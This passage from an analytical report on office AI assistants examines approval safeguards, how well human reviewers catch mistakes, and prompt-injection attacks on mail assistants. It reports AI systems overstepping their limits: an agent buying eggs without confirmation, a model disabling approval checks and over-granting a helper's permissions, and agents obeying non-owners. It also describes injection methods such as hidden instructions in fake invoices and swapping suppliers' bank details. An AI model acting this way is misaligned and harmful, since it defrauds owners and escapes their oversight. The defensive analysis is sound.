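Products and their users can combine several designs, and each one leaves different mistakes uncaught.

| Design | In the invoice task | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | The owner agrees to every download, entry and message | Mistakes that are visible only in the whole, such as a missing invoice; anything the owner approves out of habit |
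| Approval of a plan | The owner agrees to the list of stages before work starts | Whatever the assistant finds or gets wrong later |
| Drafts instead of sending | The email waits in the drafts folder | Changes already made to files; drafts that nobody opens |
| Preview of changes | The owner sees the old and new names of all forty files | Omissions, because a missed invoice isn't on the list |
| Standing permission | The assistant may always email the accountant | The unusual case, such as the right recipient with the wrong attachment |
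| Spending limit | The assistant may spend nothing, or up to $20 | Harm that costs no money at first, such as a disclosure; repeated small purchases, if the limit applies to each one |
| Delayed sending with undo | The email leaves after an hour unless the owner cancels it | Everything, if the owner is away |

A preview is usually the best choice for files because it replaces many questions with one. In the example above, answering forty questions about names would cost $10 of the owner's time, while reading a single list might take a minute. A draft suits the email because the owner can read it whenever convenient.

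Approving a plan is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because a plan shows what the assistant intends to do but not how well it will do it. The owner can catch a misunderstood request, but the assistant can still follow a good plan, such as "Find the invoices, total them and email the summary", and email the wrong total.

When sending is delayed, the owner's silence counts as consent. Gmail gives people up to 30 seconds to undo sending, which is enough if they notice a mistake just after clicking "Send", but an owner who has left an assistant to work alone won't be watching. An hour's delay would be much more useful, but only if the owner gets a notification and reads it.

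Operator had a stricter safeguard called watch mode. On sensitive websites such as email services, Operator paused whenever the user became inactive or left the page. This let the user see every action, but it took up most of the time that delegation was supposed to save.

Standing permissions tend to outlast the reason for granting them. OpenAI tested this with dots, its always-on agents, which run on GPT-6 Astra. Each test was a series of related tasks whose permissions often changed without the user saying so. Dots exceeded the intended scope to a moderate degree in 8.6% of samples when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten. These violations included carrying information from one task into another and editing a shared document. No sample contained a severe breach. The result is a good argument for having an office assistant's permissions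 expire at the end of each task.

An assistant may also loosen the controls itself. In one simulated task, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing software tests and merge the fixes when they met certain conditions. Without asking the user, Astra gave the helper every action available through its chat, source-code and task connections, and switched off approval for individual actions. Approval settings are therefore safer where the assistant can't change them.

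### How often assistants stop when they should

OpenAI has published confirmation rates for several of its agents since January 2025. These rates measure how often an agent asked before taking an action that required confirmation. The first Operator test covered 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action.

| Agent or model | Report | General rate | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
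| Operator | January 2025 | 92% | Not given | Not given |
| Operator, with the o3 model | May 2025 | 94% | 100% | Not given |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 91.0% | 100% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 94% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 93% | 98% | 99% |

The general rate has barely moved in a year and a half, although the models have improved a lot. The test may be part of the reason. OpenAI says in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that 91.0% is an underestimate, because many apparent failures were errors in the evaluation. The tests may also have changed between reports, so differences of a point or two mean little.

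Small failure rates still matter to someone who delegates every day. If an assistant stops for approval 93% of the times it should, and 20 actions a month need approval, it has a 77% chance of missing at least one each month, assuming the misses are independent. At 99%, the chance is 18%.

A confirmation rate doesn't show how often an assistant interrupts unnecessarily, so an assistant that asked before every action would score 100% despite being almost useless. For the version of Auto-review that checks dots, OpenAI measured both how many forbidden actions the reviewer blocked in edited examples and how many of 5,000 real, unedited employee requests it refused. The reviewer did slightly worse when it was unclear whether the user had authorized an action.

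Approval requests also depend on users noticing mistakes. Before adding safeguards to Operator, OpenAI ran the model on 100 ordinary requests and found 13 mistakes. Eight were reversible within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. This is close to the 92% confirmation rate, so OpenAI probably assumed that users catch nearly every mistake when asked. If they caught half, the reduction would be about 46%.

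#### A harder test in 2026

The September system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a tougher test. OpenAI gave its models tasks in realistic email, messaging, browsing and sales programs, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the test with and without the default confirmation policy.

| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
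|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorized message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

Some rates for particular outcomes are higher than the overall rate, presumably because each covers only the tasks where that outcome was a danger.

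In the July test, Sol asked for approval before 98% of financial transactions. In this test, it made unauthorized transactions in 7.4% of cases, even with the policy. The most likely explanation is that Sol identifies obvious purchases but sometimes gets wrong what the user has allowed. Everyday requests probably fall between the two tests.

The written policy helped Sol a great deal and Astra only slightly, so most of Astra's improvement comes from the model itself. Owners whose assistants work without such a policy should therefore still get most of that improvement, but rewording the policy probably won't remove much of the remaining 3%.

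### The eggs that nobody approved

The best-known case of an assistant acting without approval involved OpenAI's Operator, about two weeks after its release. The AI Incident Database's *Operator* dates it to 7 February 2025. Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist, described it in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025).

Fowler asked Operator only to look for the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery, and signed in to his grocery delivery services so that it could search them. This also gave Operator access to the credit cards saved there. It found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price. Operator switched to Instacart instead, and Fowler walked away from the computer.

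A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19 without asking him to confirm. Priority delivery, a tip and other fees brought the total to $31.43. OpenAI acknowledged that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards and said it was working on stricter confirmation requirements.

Operator had a rule that covered purchases, but it relied on the model to apply the rule, and nothing in the software blocked the payment when the model didn't. A spending limit of zero or a delivery account with no saved card would have prevented the purchase.

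An approval prompt might not have been enough. Operator reported the total as $19.68, probably because the checkout screen hid some of the fees. If it had asked Fowler to approve a $19.68 order, he would have been judging the wrong price. A prompt is more trustworthy if the software takes the amount directly from the shop or the bank rather than from the model.

### Fewer stops in 2026

In August 2026, Anthropic let Claude send Gmail messages as well as draft them. The update, available only on paid plans, also let Claude forward messages and manage files in Google Drive. Claude asks permission before sending by default, but users can turn this off. On the Team and Enterprise plans, administrators decide whether members may do so. TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply* says in its headline that Claude can send messages without asking permission, which is true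 only when the default has been changed.

OpenAI's dots, which followed at the end of September, go further because they work when nobody is present. They handle recurring jobs on their own cloud computers and follow up by email, text message and Slack. OpenAI wrote a separate confirmation policy for them and revised it after early testing found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. The changes worked in the scenarios OpenAI retested, including some where the user had told a dot never to ask permission.

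The trend isn't uniform. OpenAI warns developers that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask a question when the answer could change the result, and that it may stop when users expect it to make a reasonable assumption and continue. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork waits for the user's approval before sending an email.

The approval rule supports fewer stops as assistants improve, because *q* falls and some questions are no longer worth asking. *c* can also be high, for example when a question comes up overnight and holds up the work until morning. People may also consider important questions more carefully if assistants stop asking unimportant ones. OpenAI argues that users can delegate with "greater confidence in Astra's judgment", and the fall in unwanted outcomes without a confirmation policy, from 18.8% to 3.4%, supports that.

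The case against rests mainly on *L*. TechRadar quotes one user who feared that Claude would reveal confidential costs or another client's intellectual property, and who doubted that an apology would win the client back. Newer models aren't always better behaved. In late September, Kobie (2026) reported in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that OpenAI was holding back a new model because it didn't stay within the scope of its tasks.

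A stronger objection is that these safety tests measure only part of *q*. They count actions the user didn't authorize, such as an unwanted purchase. They probably wouldn't count an email the user asked for that went to the right accountant with the wrong total, although that is a wrong action under the approval rule. The best assistants still get something wrong in at least a third of long office tasks. Even if an assistant never exceeded its authority, that error rate would be far above the one-in-fifty break-even rate for sending the summary.

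A single approval setting for all email is therefore too crude. If the assistant only acknowledges that an invoice has arrived, a mistake might cost $5. With the same *d* and *c* as before, asking for approval would be worthwhile only if more than 80% of the acknowledgments were wrong, so the owner can reasonably let the assistant send them without asking. The quarterly summary should still wait for approval. If the owner turns off approval for the summary too, the assistant may still do good work, but its success no longer counts toward the forecast because nobody reviews the consequential step.

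## How well people catch an assistant's mistakes

An approval step protects the owner only if the owner notices mistakes. The catch rate is the share of wrong actions that reviewers stop when shown them. The examples in the previous section used 50%. Measured rates range from about 14% to 76%, depending on the work and what reviewers see.

A review can fail even when the assistant stops at the right moment. The owner may lack the context to spot the error, as when a supplier's invoice never made it onto the list. The assistant's request may also look harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example much like our invoice task. A user asks an assistant to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. The assistant copies the individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to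 send that file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains the rows the user wanted left out.

Most of an assistant's requests for approval are fine. If 98 in 100 are correct, a reviewer who approves them all unread is right 98% of the time and may never hear about the two mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. Older research on automated systems describes automation bias, a related tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for independent evidence.

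### Flawed plans that people trusted

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) describes an experiment in which 248 people used a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. The assistant, which ran on GPT-3.5, wrote a plan and then carried it out. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Three of the six plans had flaws.

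The clearest test was a request for two currency transactions. The plan put both into one step, but the assistant could take only one action per step, so it skipped one. The task always failed unless somebody edited the plan. Only about 16% of the 127 people who couldn't edit the plan said they didn't trust it to produce the right result.

These people expressed distrust about 13% of the time for both the three flawed plans and the three correct ones, so their answers did not distinguish good plans from bad. This comparison is slightly unfair to them, because the other two flaws were less serious. With no human help, the assistant still paid the credit card bill correctly in 78% of attempts.

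Taking part in the work had mixed effects. People who could edit the currency plan raised its success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. But some participants spoiled plans that were already correct. On an alarm-setting task, success fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit the plan but not the actions. On a travel task, the assistant often chose an itinerary that conflicted with the request. Having people approve each action raised success from 6% to 23%, so most people still let a wrong itinerary through. Reviewing both the plan and the actions was also more mentally demanding.

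GPT-3.5 is very old by now. But the reviewers mistakenly trusted a plan because it was tidy and sounded sensible, and newer models write much tidier plans.

### Experiments in 2026

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an experimental Microsoft assistant that can use a browser, run code and handle files. Each study had 12 participants from a large technology company. In the first, participants asked the assistant how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of the attempts, the assistant couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three people noticed.

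The third study tested review under nearly ideal conditions. Participants judged finished answers, half of which were wrong. They had about five minutes for each answer, could use the web freely, had nothing else to do, and knew they were looking for errors. The published averages imply that participants using the ordinary display caught 13 of 24 wrong answers, or 54%.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code had a hidden defect but passed the supplied checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 defects, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

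In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check of their own, but it was often the wrong check. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a member's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would. The owner of our invoices could make the same mistake by confirming that the spreadsheet adds up without checking whether it includes the credit notes. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize what it meant.

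Hossain and colleagues tested tasks closer to an office assistant's work, asking 80 volunteers to approve or deny requests involving email and calendars, cloud documents and purchasing. Each person made 12 decisions, and half the requests broke a restriction the user had set. Four groups of 20 saw different displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Wrong requests stopped | Correct requests rejected | Median time |
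|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details, such as file and recipient | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a log in time order | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence of approving | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

People who saw only a short description missed more than half of the wrong requests. They would probably miss a larger share at work, because real assistants are rarely wrong half the time and reviewers have less reason to be suspicious.

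### Review in daily use

Most field data come from programming, where people have used agents longest. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. This doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3% of requests were bad. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do object when they have something substantial to read.

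Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, Anthropic replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Testers blocked it 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people may be more careful with their own mail. Anthropic was also making the case for a product that replaces these requests. Even so, the true catch rate would have to be far higher than 13.6% to be good.

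Longer-term data weakly support the same conclusion. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The agents may have improved, which would justify approving more of their code, and the study had no direct measure of code quality. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything.

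### What gets through in 1,000 actions

Suppose an assistant takes 1,000 consequential actions and gets 2% of them, or 20, wrong. It stops for approval on 95% of these errors, so reviewers see 19. If they catch 60% of those, they stop 11.4 and approve 7.6. Including the one error that nobody reviewed, 8.6 get through.

If *N* is the number of actions, *q* the share that are wrong, *r* the share of wrong actions for which the assistant stops, and *d* the catch rate, then

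*errors that get through = N × q × (1 − r × d)*

The next table halves each kind of failure in turn.

| Change | Errors that get through |
|---|---|
| No change | 8.6 |
| The assistant makes half as many errors (2% to 1%) | 4.3 |
| The assistant misses half as many stops (95% to 97.5%) | 8.3 |
| Reviewers miss half as many errors (60% to 80%) | 4.8 |

Getting the assistant to stop for approval more reliably hardly helps. Even if it always stopped, 8.0 errors would get through, because reviewers would approve most of its errors. Halving the assistant's errors helps most, and better review helps almost as much. Owners can reduce errors a little by writing clearer requests, but any further reduction requires a better model, so their effort is best spent on catching more errors in review.

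A better model could also make reviewers less alert. If errors halve but the catch rate falls from 60% to about 15%, the number that get through is back to 8.6. The owner is better off only if the catch rate stays above that 15%. A rate that low is possible, since Anthropic's testers were already below it.

The 60% is a fairly generous assumption. The table below puts measured catch rates into the same calculation.

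| Experiment | What people reviewed | Catch rate | Errors that get through, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dangerous commands | 14% | 17 |
| He and colleagues | The flawed currency plan | 16% | 17 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code with hidden defects | 39% | 13 |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | Office requests | 45% | 11 |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Answers found on the web | 54% | 10 |
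| Hossain and colleagues, consequence shown | Office requests | 76% | 6 |

These experiments used different errors, so the table can't show which reviewers were best. The 2% is also too low for long tasks. If 10% of quarterly summaries were wrong, every figure in the last column would be five times as high.

### Do experienced users supervise better?

Some researchers think approval rates make human oversight look worse than it is. They argue that experienced users stop vetting every action because they have found a better way to supervise, which is to let the assistant work, watch for trouble and step in when needed. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they also set limits beforehand, planned jointly with the agent, monitored it live and reviewed its work afterward, most of which an approval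 log would not record.

In Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions from February 2026, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who had completed about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to Blockchain News. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

This is a real change in how people supervise, but the interruption rate doesn't show whether people interrupted when the agent was wrong, or how many errors they missed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same data as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Part of the shift toward automatic approval may also come from people changing a default they dislike. Claude Code asked for approval of every action unless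 users changed the setting, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text.

Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between using agents often and finding defects. Skill in the programming language did matter. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. However, *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that only 8.6% of 303 people noticed that their assistant had been turned against them, and that technical experts often did worse than others.

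For office work, an owner who knows the suppliers is probably a better reviewer than an AI enthusiast who doesn't. Interrupting the assistant works only while somebody is watching and the action can be undone, so it suits renaming files or drafting a summary, but not sending email.

### Which remedies work

Fewer requests should help, given how quickly Anthropic's testers stopped noticing danger. At a 5% catch rate, a reviewer who sees 19 wrong actions stops about one. If the assistant showed only 10 of them, among far fewer requests, and the catch rate stayed at 17%, the reviewer would stop 1.7 on average. Asking less often could therefore be safer, even though the reviewer would never see the other nine.

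People also stop reviewing an assistant's actions when there are too many to review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, actions had gone through on automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

Choosing when to ask for a check is harder than asking less often. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labeled 125 agent actions as risky or not and agreed only moderately (a score of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so any fixed choice of which actions to check will seem fussy to some owners and reckless to others. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) used a model of how people find and repair errors to place a few checks during a task. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred this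 to checking only at the end, and participants finished about 13.5% sooner with the checks during the task. These headline results don't show whether people missed fewer errors.

**Showing what will change** has better support. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, showing reviewers the exact details, the original instruction and the log raised the catch rate by more than 22 points. Arranging the same facts around the consequence added another eight points, but that gain could be due to chance.

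When errors are rare, the extra caution mostly blocks correct requests. If reviewers behaved the same way with 1,000 requests of which 20 were wrong, the fullest display would help them stop 15 wrong requests instead of nine, but they would also reject 139 correct ones instead of 82. An owner would soon tire of that and probably start approving more requests.

Explicit checks may avoid this trade-off. In *Self-Regression-Test* (2026), 18 software-engineering students made 1,080 judgments about whether updates to an agent had preserved its earlier behavior. Each student saw the differences between versions in three displays in turn, first alone, then with raw logs, and then with a list of test results. The test results reduced both missed errors and false alarms. For the invoice task, the equivalent would be a list next to the draft email showing whether the number of files matches the number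 of messages and whether the total matches the invoices.

**Links to sources** have a mixed record. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three ways of presenting a finished answer. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the assistant's steps, 52% with linked citations, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. People who accepted wrong answers often said the process looked reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did worst. Each format came with different tasks, so the ranking is tentative.

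The researchers then combined the requirements list with links to the evidence. Participants found errors faster than with the ordinary display, in 230 seconds instead of 271, but the published averages suggest that they caught the same number, 13 of 24. When they missed an error, they were more confident than with the ordinary display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. A row of green check marks may have reassured some people who should have kept looking.

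**A second model** that checks the assistant's actions has the highest measured catch rates. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to its testers. People stopped only six of the 116 commands that it let through. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of violations. Both tests covered forbidden or dangerous actions, so neither shows how well a second model would catch a wrong total in an otherwise proper email.

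A second model can replace a human reviewer or help one. Anthropic chose to replace the reviewer for most actions. In August it made automatic review the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, and in October it announced the same default for most Claude apps. Actions that the second model considers safe go ahead without a person's approval. This may be safer than having a tired person click through approval requests, but it doesn't count toward the forecast. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

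Alternatively, a second model can read the log first and tell the owner where to look. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduced a benchmark that tests whether a model can find consequential choices the assistant never mentioned and point to the evidence. In the invoice task, such a model might report that the assistant took "this quarter" to mean the calendar quarter. The owner could judge in seconds whether that was right, but would probably never have found it in the log.

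**Confidence estimates** are the weakest remedy so far. On open-ended tasks, an assistant's stated confidence still doesn't reliably indicate which work is wrong. He and colleagues also cite earlier work in which better-calibrated trust wasn't enough to improve people's decisions. In the tasks with hidden defects, reviewers' confidence in themselves was no more reliable. The time they spent was more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't.

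Feedback on missed errors looks more promising. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Practice may explain some of the gain. Alertness may fade quickly, since people fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a visible failure but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. That last figure comes from only six people. An office could provide regular feedback by planting a known error in an occasional draft and telling the reviewer afterward, as long as the software blocks the planted draft from being sent.

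## Malicious instructions in emails and files, and assistants that exceed their authority

Most of the wrong actions discussed so far were accidents. An outsider can also cause one deliberately by putting instructions in an email, a file or a web page for the assistant to read, an attack known as prompt injection. Office assistants are especially exposed to it because anyone who has the owner's email address can send them text.

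### Why an assistant can't simply ignore strangers

Ordinary software separates commands from data. If an email contains the sentence "delete everything in this folder", a mail program displays it and deletes nothing, because it takes commands only from its menus and buttons. A language model lacks this separation because the harness gives it the owner's request, the list of tools and the contents of the emails as one long text, and the model uses all of it to work out what to do next. The harness can label the emails as untrusted, and developers train models to respect such labels, but the model can still follow an instruction in an email if it looks like part of the task.

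Some instructions in emails are part of the job. If a supplier writes "please use the corrected invoice attached, not Monday's", the assistant should use the corrected one. An assistant that ignored every request in an email would do the work badly, so the assistant has to judge which requests the owner would want it to follow.

Models are much better at resisting direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's standing instructions, than indirect ones, which arrive in outside content. In OpenAI's October figures, GPT-6 Sol, one of the company's newer models, resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but only 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*).

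Suppose a stranger sends the owner of our small business a fake invoice containing an instruction for the assistant to send the whole invoice folder to another address. The assistant opens the message because the owner asked it to find invoices. It can read the folder, which contains bank details, and it can send email. The theft requires outside text, access to private data and a way to send that data. A mail assistant by definition handles outside text and private data, and the ability to send email is a large part of why people want one.

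Blocking outgoing email may not be enough to prevent leaks, since an assistant can also disclose information by sharing a folder or filling in a web form. The attacker also may not need to steal information. If the injected text gets the assistant to replace a regular supplier's bank details in a spreadsheet with the attacker's, the owner will send the attacker the next payment.

### Invoice fraud written for assistants

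Criminals have started to write emails aimed at both people and AI systems. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that Sublime Security, an email security company, observed on 22 October 2026. The emails impersonated a North American cybersecurity firm and demanded about $88,000, mainly from financial controllers. They included a fake chain of earlier replies, messages that appeared to come from the recipient's own chief executive or co-founder, and a 10% discount that was about to expire.

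A person who opened one of the emails saw an ordinary fraudulent invoice. The email also contained invisible text addressed to any assistant that summarized or acted on the mailbox. In the same month, Barracuda, another security company, found phishing emails aimed at both people and assistants (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*).

The campaign is evidence that criminals consider assistants worth attacking, but not that the attack works. It also shows a weakness in human review, because even a careful owner who opened the original email to check the assistant's work would not have seen the instruction.

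Researchers had already shown that such an attack could succeed against a widely used product. Cross cites EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract data without the user clicking anything.

### How often attacks succeed

Published attack success rates range from under 1% to over 90% because both the models and the tests differ a lot. A test is harder for the model if attackers can try many times or rewrite the attack after seeing how the model responds.

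The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan in which a single strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time, so the model seems to resist attacks consistently in some situations and fail fairly quickly in others. Opus 4.5 is a year old and newer models do better, but a low success rate for one attempt is still a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker will succeed.

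Developers also test in different ways. VentureBeat compared the disclosures for two models from the first half of 2026. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5's connectors with attacks it already knew about. Anthropic tested Claude in four settings against an adaptive attacker, then paid outsiders to spend a week trying to break the model. Digital Applied's (2026) review of Anthropic's next system card gives results for coding tasks, with an adaptive attacker and 200 attempts per scenario.

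The test closest to office work is PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*. PromptArmor took tasks from GDPval, the benchmark of professional work described earlier, and added attacks modeled on real ones. An attack counted as successful if it did something harmful, such as stealing data or changing a system without permission. PromptArmor sells protection against these attacks and advertises the benchmark as having the highest success rates against leading models, so it has an interest in alarming results.

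| Model | Tester and setting | Successful attacks | Could attackers adapt? | Repeated attempts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI, connectors | 3.7% | No | Unclear |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with safeguards | Anthropic, web browser | 0.5% | Yes | Unclear |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic, coding | 0.41% | Yes | 200 per scenario |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI, indirect attacks | 2.9% | Unclear | Unclear |
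| Gemini 4 Carbon | PromptArmor, office tasks | 2.4% | Unclear | Apparently five runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | PromptArmor, office tasks | 7.6% | Unclear | Apparently five runs |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | PromptArmor, office tasks | 10.0% | Unclear | Apparently five runs |
| Grok 4.7 | PromptArmor, office tasks | 33.3% | Unclear | Apparently five runs |

The margins of error in PromptArmor's test are about four points for Astra and Fable 5.2, so the test can't rank them, but Gemini 4 Carbon looks better than Fable 5.2. Progress has been fast. 33.3% of the same attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that preceded Astra.

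Fable 5.2's 10% rate is far above those of earlier Claude models in Anthropic's own tests, but I wouldn't conclude that Claude has become worse, because the tests differed. Anthropic tested coding and web browsing, in one case with extra safeguards. PromptArmor used long office tasks, in which a model may more easily mistake a strange request for part of the work. The gap is a good reason not to apply a rate from one setting to another.

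#### Six thousand emails and no leak

*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reports a much more reassuring result from a real mailbox. Irarrázaval invited the public to email an OpenClaw assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and try to make it reveal the contents of a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, but the assistant never revealed the secret. Some senders posed as administrators or invented emergencies, and one sent 20 variations in four minutes.

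The true success rate would almost certainly be below 0.05% if the 6,000 attempts had been independent and typical of what a criminal would do, but they weren't. The assistant had instructions not to reply, so the senders learned little from their failures. They all wanted the same file, which the assistant had instructions to protect. After about 500 emails, the assistant wrote in its memory that this was probably a security exercise. Obvious attacks also made it suspicious of later emails in the same batch, until Irarrázaval changed the set-up so that it read each separately.

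Skilled attackers do better. In a three-week Gray Swan competition with $40,000 in prizes, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, in scenarios that included email assistants. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. An attempt counted as a success only if the assistant did the harmful thing and hid it from the user.

Irarrázaval became less worried about prompt injection, which seems fair for a casual attack on one mailbox whose assistant uses a strong model. But a criminal can send the same email to 10,000 mailboxes. If it works on 2.4% of the assistants, as in PromptArmor's test of the most resistant model, it works 240 times.

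### Defenses and their costs

The most direct defense is to train the model to resist malicious instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that learns through self-play, training against the model it attacks while that model trains against it. OpenAI built it because its latest models had already reached the top of the usual robustness tests. Some attacks still work after training, and a new model can be weaker than the old one. GPT-5.5 resisted 96.3% of known attacks on its connectors, compared with 99.8% for its predecessor.

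Training can also make a model too cautious. Kang and colleagues trained a small open model to avoid hazards, giving it full reward only if it finished the task without triggering one. They found that examples of refusing helped the model most in avoiding harm, while examples of working around a hazard did more to preserve its ability to complete tasks. An assistant that had learned mainly to refuse might refuse the supplier's genuine request to use a corrected invoice.

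Filters are separate programs that look for attacks in incoming text or in the assistant's proposed actions. They can help a great deal. VentureBeat reports that attacks hijacked Anthropic's browser agent 31% of the time before safeguards engaged, and that the rate for Opus 4.8 was 0.5% with safeguards on. But filters can also block genuine messages. If a filter wrongly held back 1% of them, a quarterly search that should return 31 messages would miss at least one about once a year. Filters are also least likely to stop attacks that resemble normal business, such as a polite note about new bank details.

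A more thorough approach separates the part of the assistant that reads from the part that acts. For the invoices, one model could read the emails without access to any tools and return only four fields: supplier, date, currency and amount. A second model, which never sees the emails, would fill in the spreadsheet and write to the accountant. It wouldn't receive a request to forward the folder, because none of the four fields can hold one. However, the amount could still be false, and the second model would also miss the supplier's request to use the corrected invoice. Somebody has to decide in advance what may pass between the two models, which is easy for a quarterly total and nearly impossible for "deal with any questions".

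Limiting permissions works even when the model has been completely fooled. Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) describes a mail connector whose developer left out the most dangerous tools instead of guarding them. The connector also refuses some recipients, depending on where the assistant found the address. In our example, the owner could allow the assistant to write only to the accountant. That would block the theft of the folder, with little inconvenience beyond updating the settings when the accountant changes. The restriction wouldn't prevent a false bank account in the spreadsheet or the wrong attachment in an email to the accountant.

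User approval is the last defense, and it has the weaknesses described in the previous two sections. Prompt injection adds another, because the attacker may also instruct the assistant to hide the malicious instructions when it describes the proposed action to the user.

These defenses work better together than alone, but none of the developers has shown that combining them gives complete protection. In a December 2025 post about securing its Atlas browser, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, much like scams aimed at people, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. The forecast doesn't depend on a full solution. Businesses still use email after decades of invoice fraud because the benefits are larger than the losses. The same may be true of an assistant that can write only to known contacts well before December 2029. I'm less confident about one that can write to anybody.

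### When the assistant oversteps by itself

Even without an attack, an assistant may do something its owner never allowed, sometimes because it obeys the wrong person. *Agents of Chaos* reports eleven case studies of agents under stress tests. In some of them, an agent followed requests from people who weren't its owner and gave them access they shouldn't have had. The case studies show that this can happen, but they don't measure how often.

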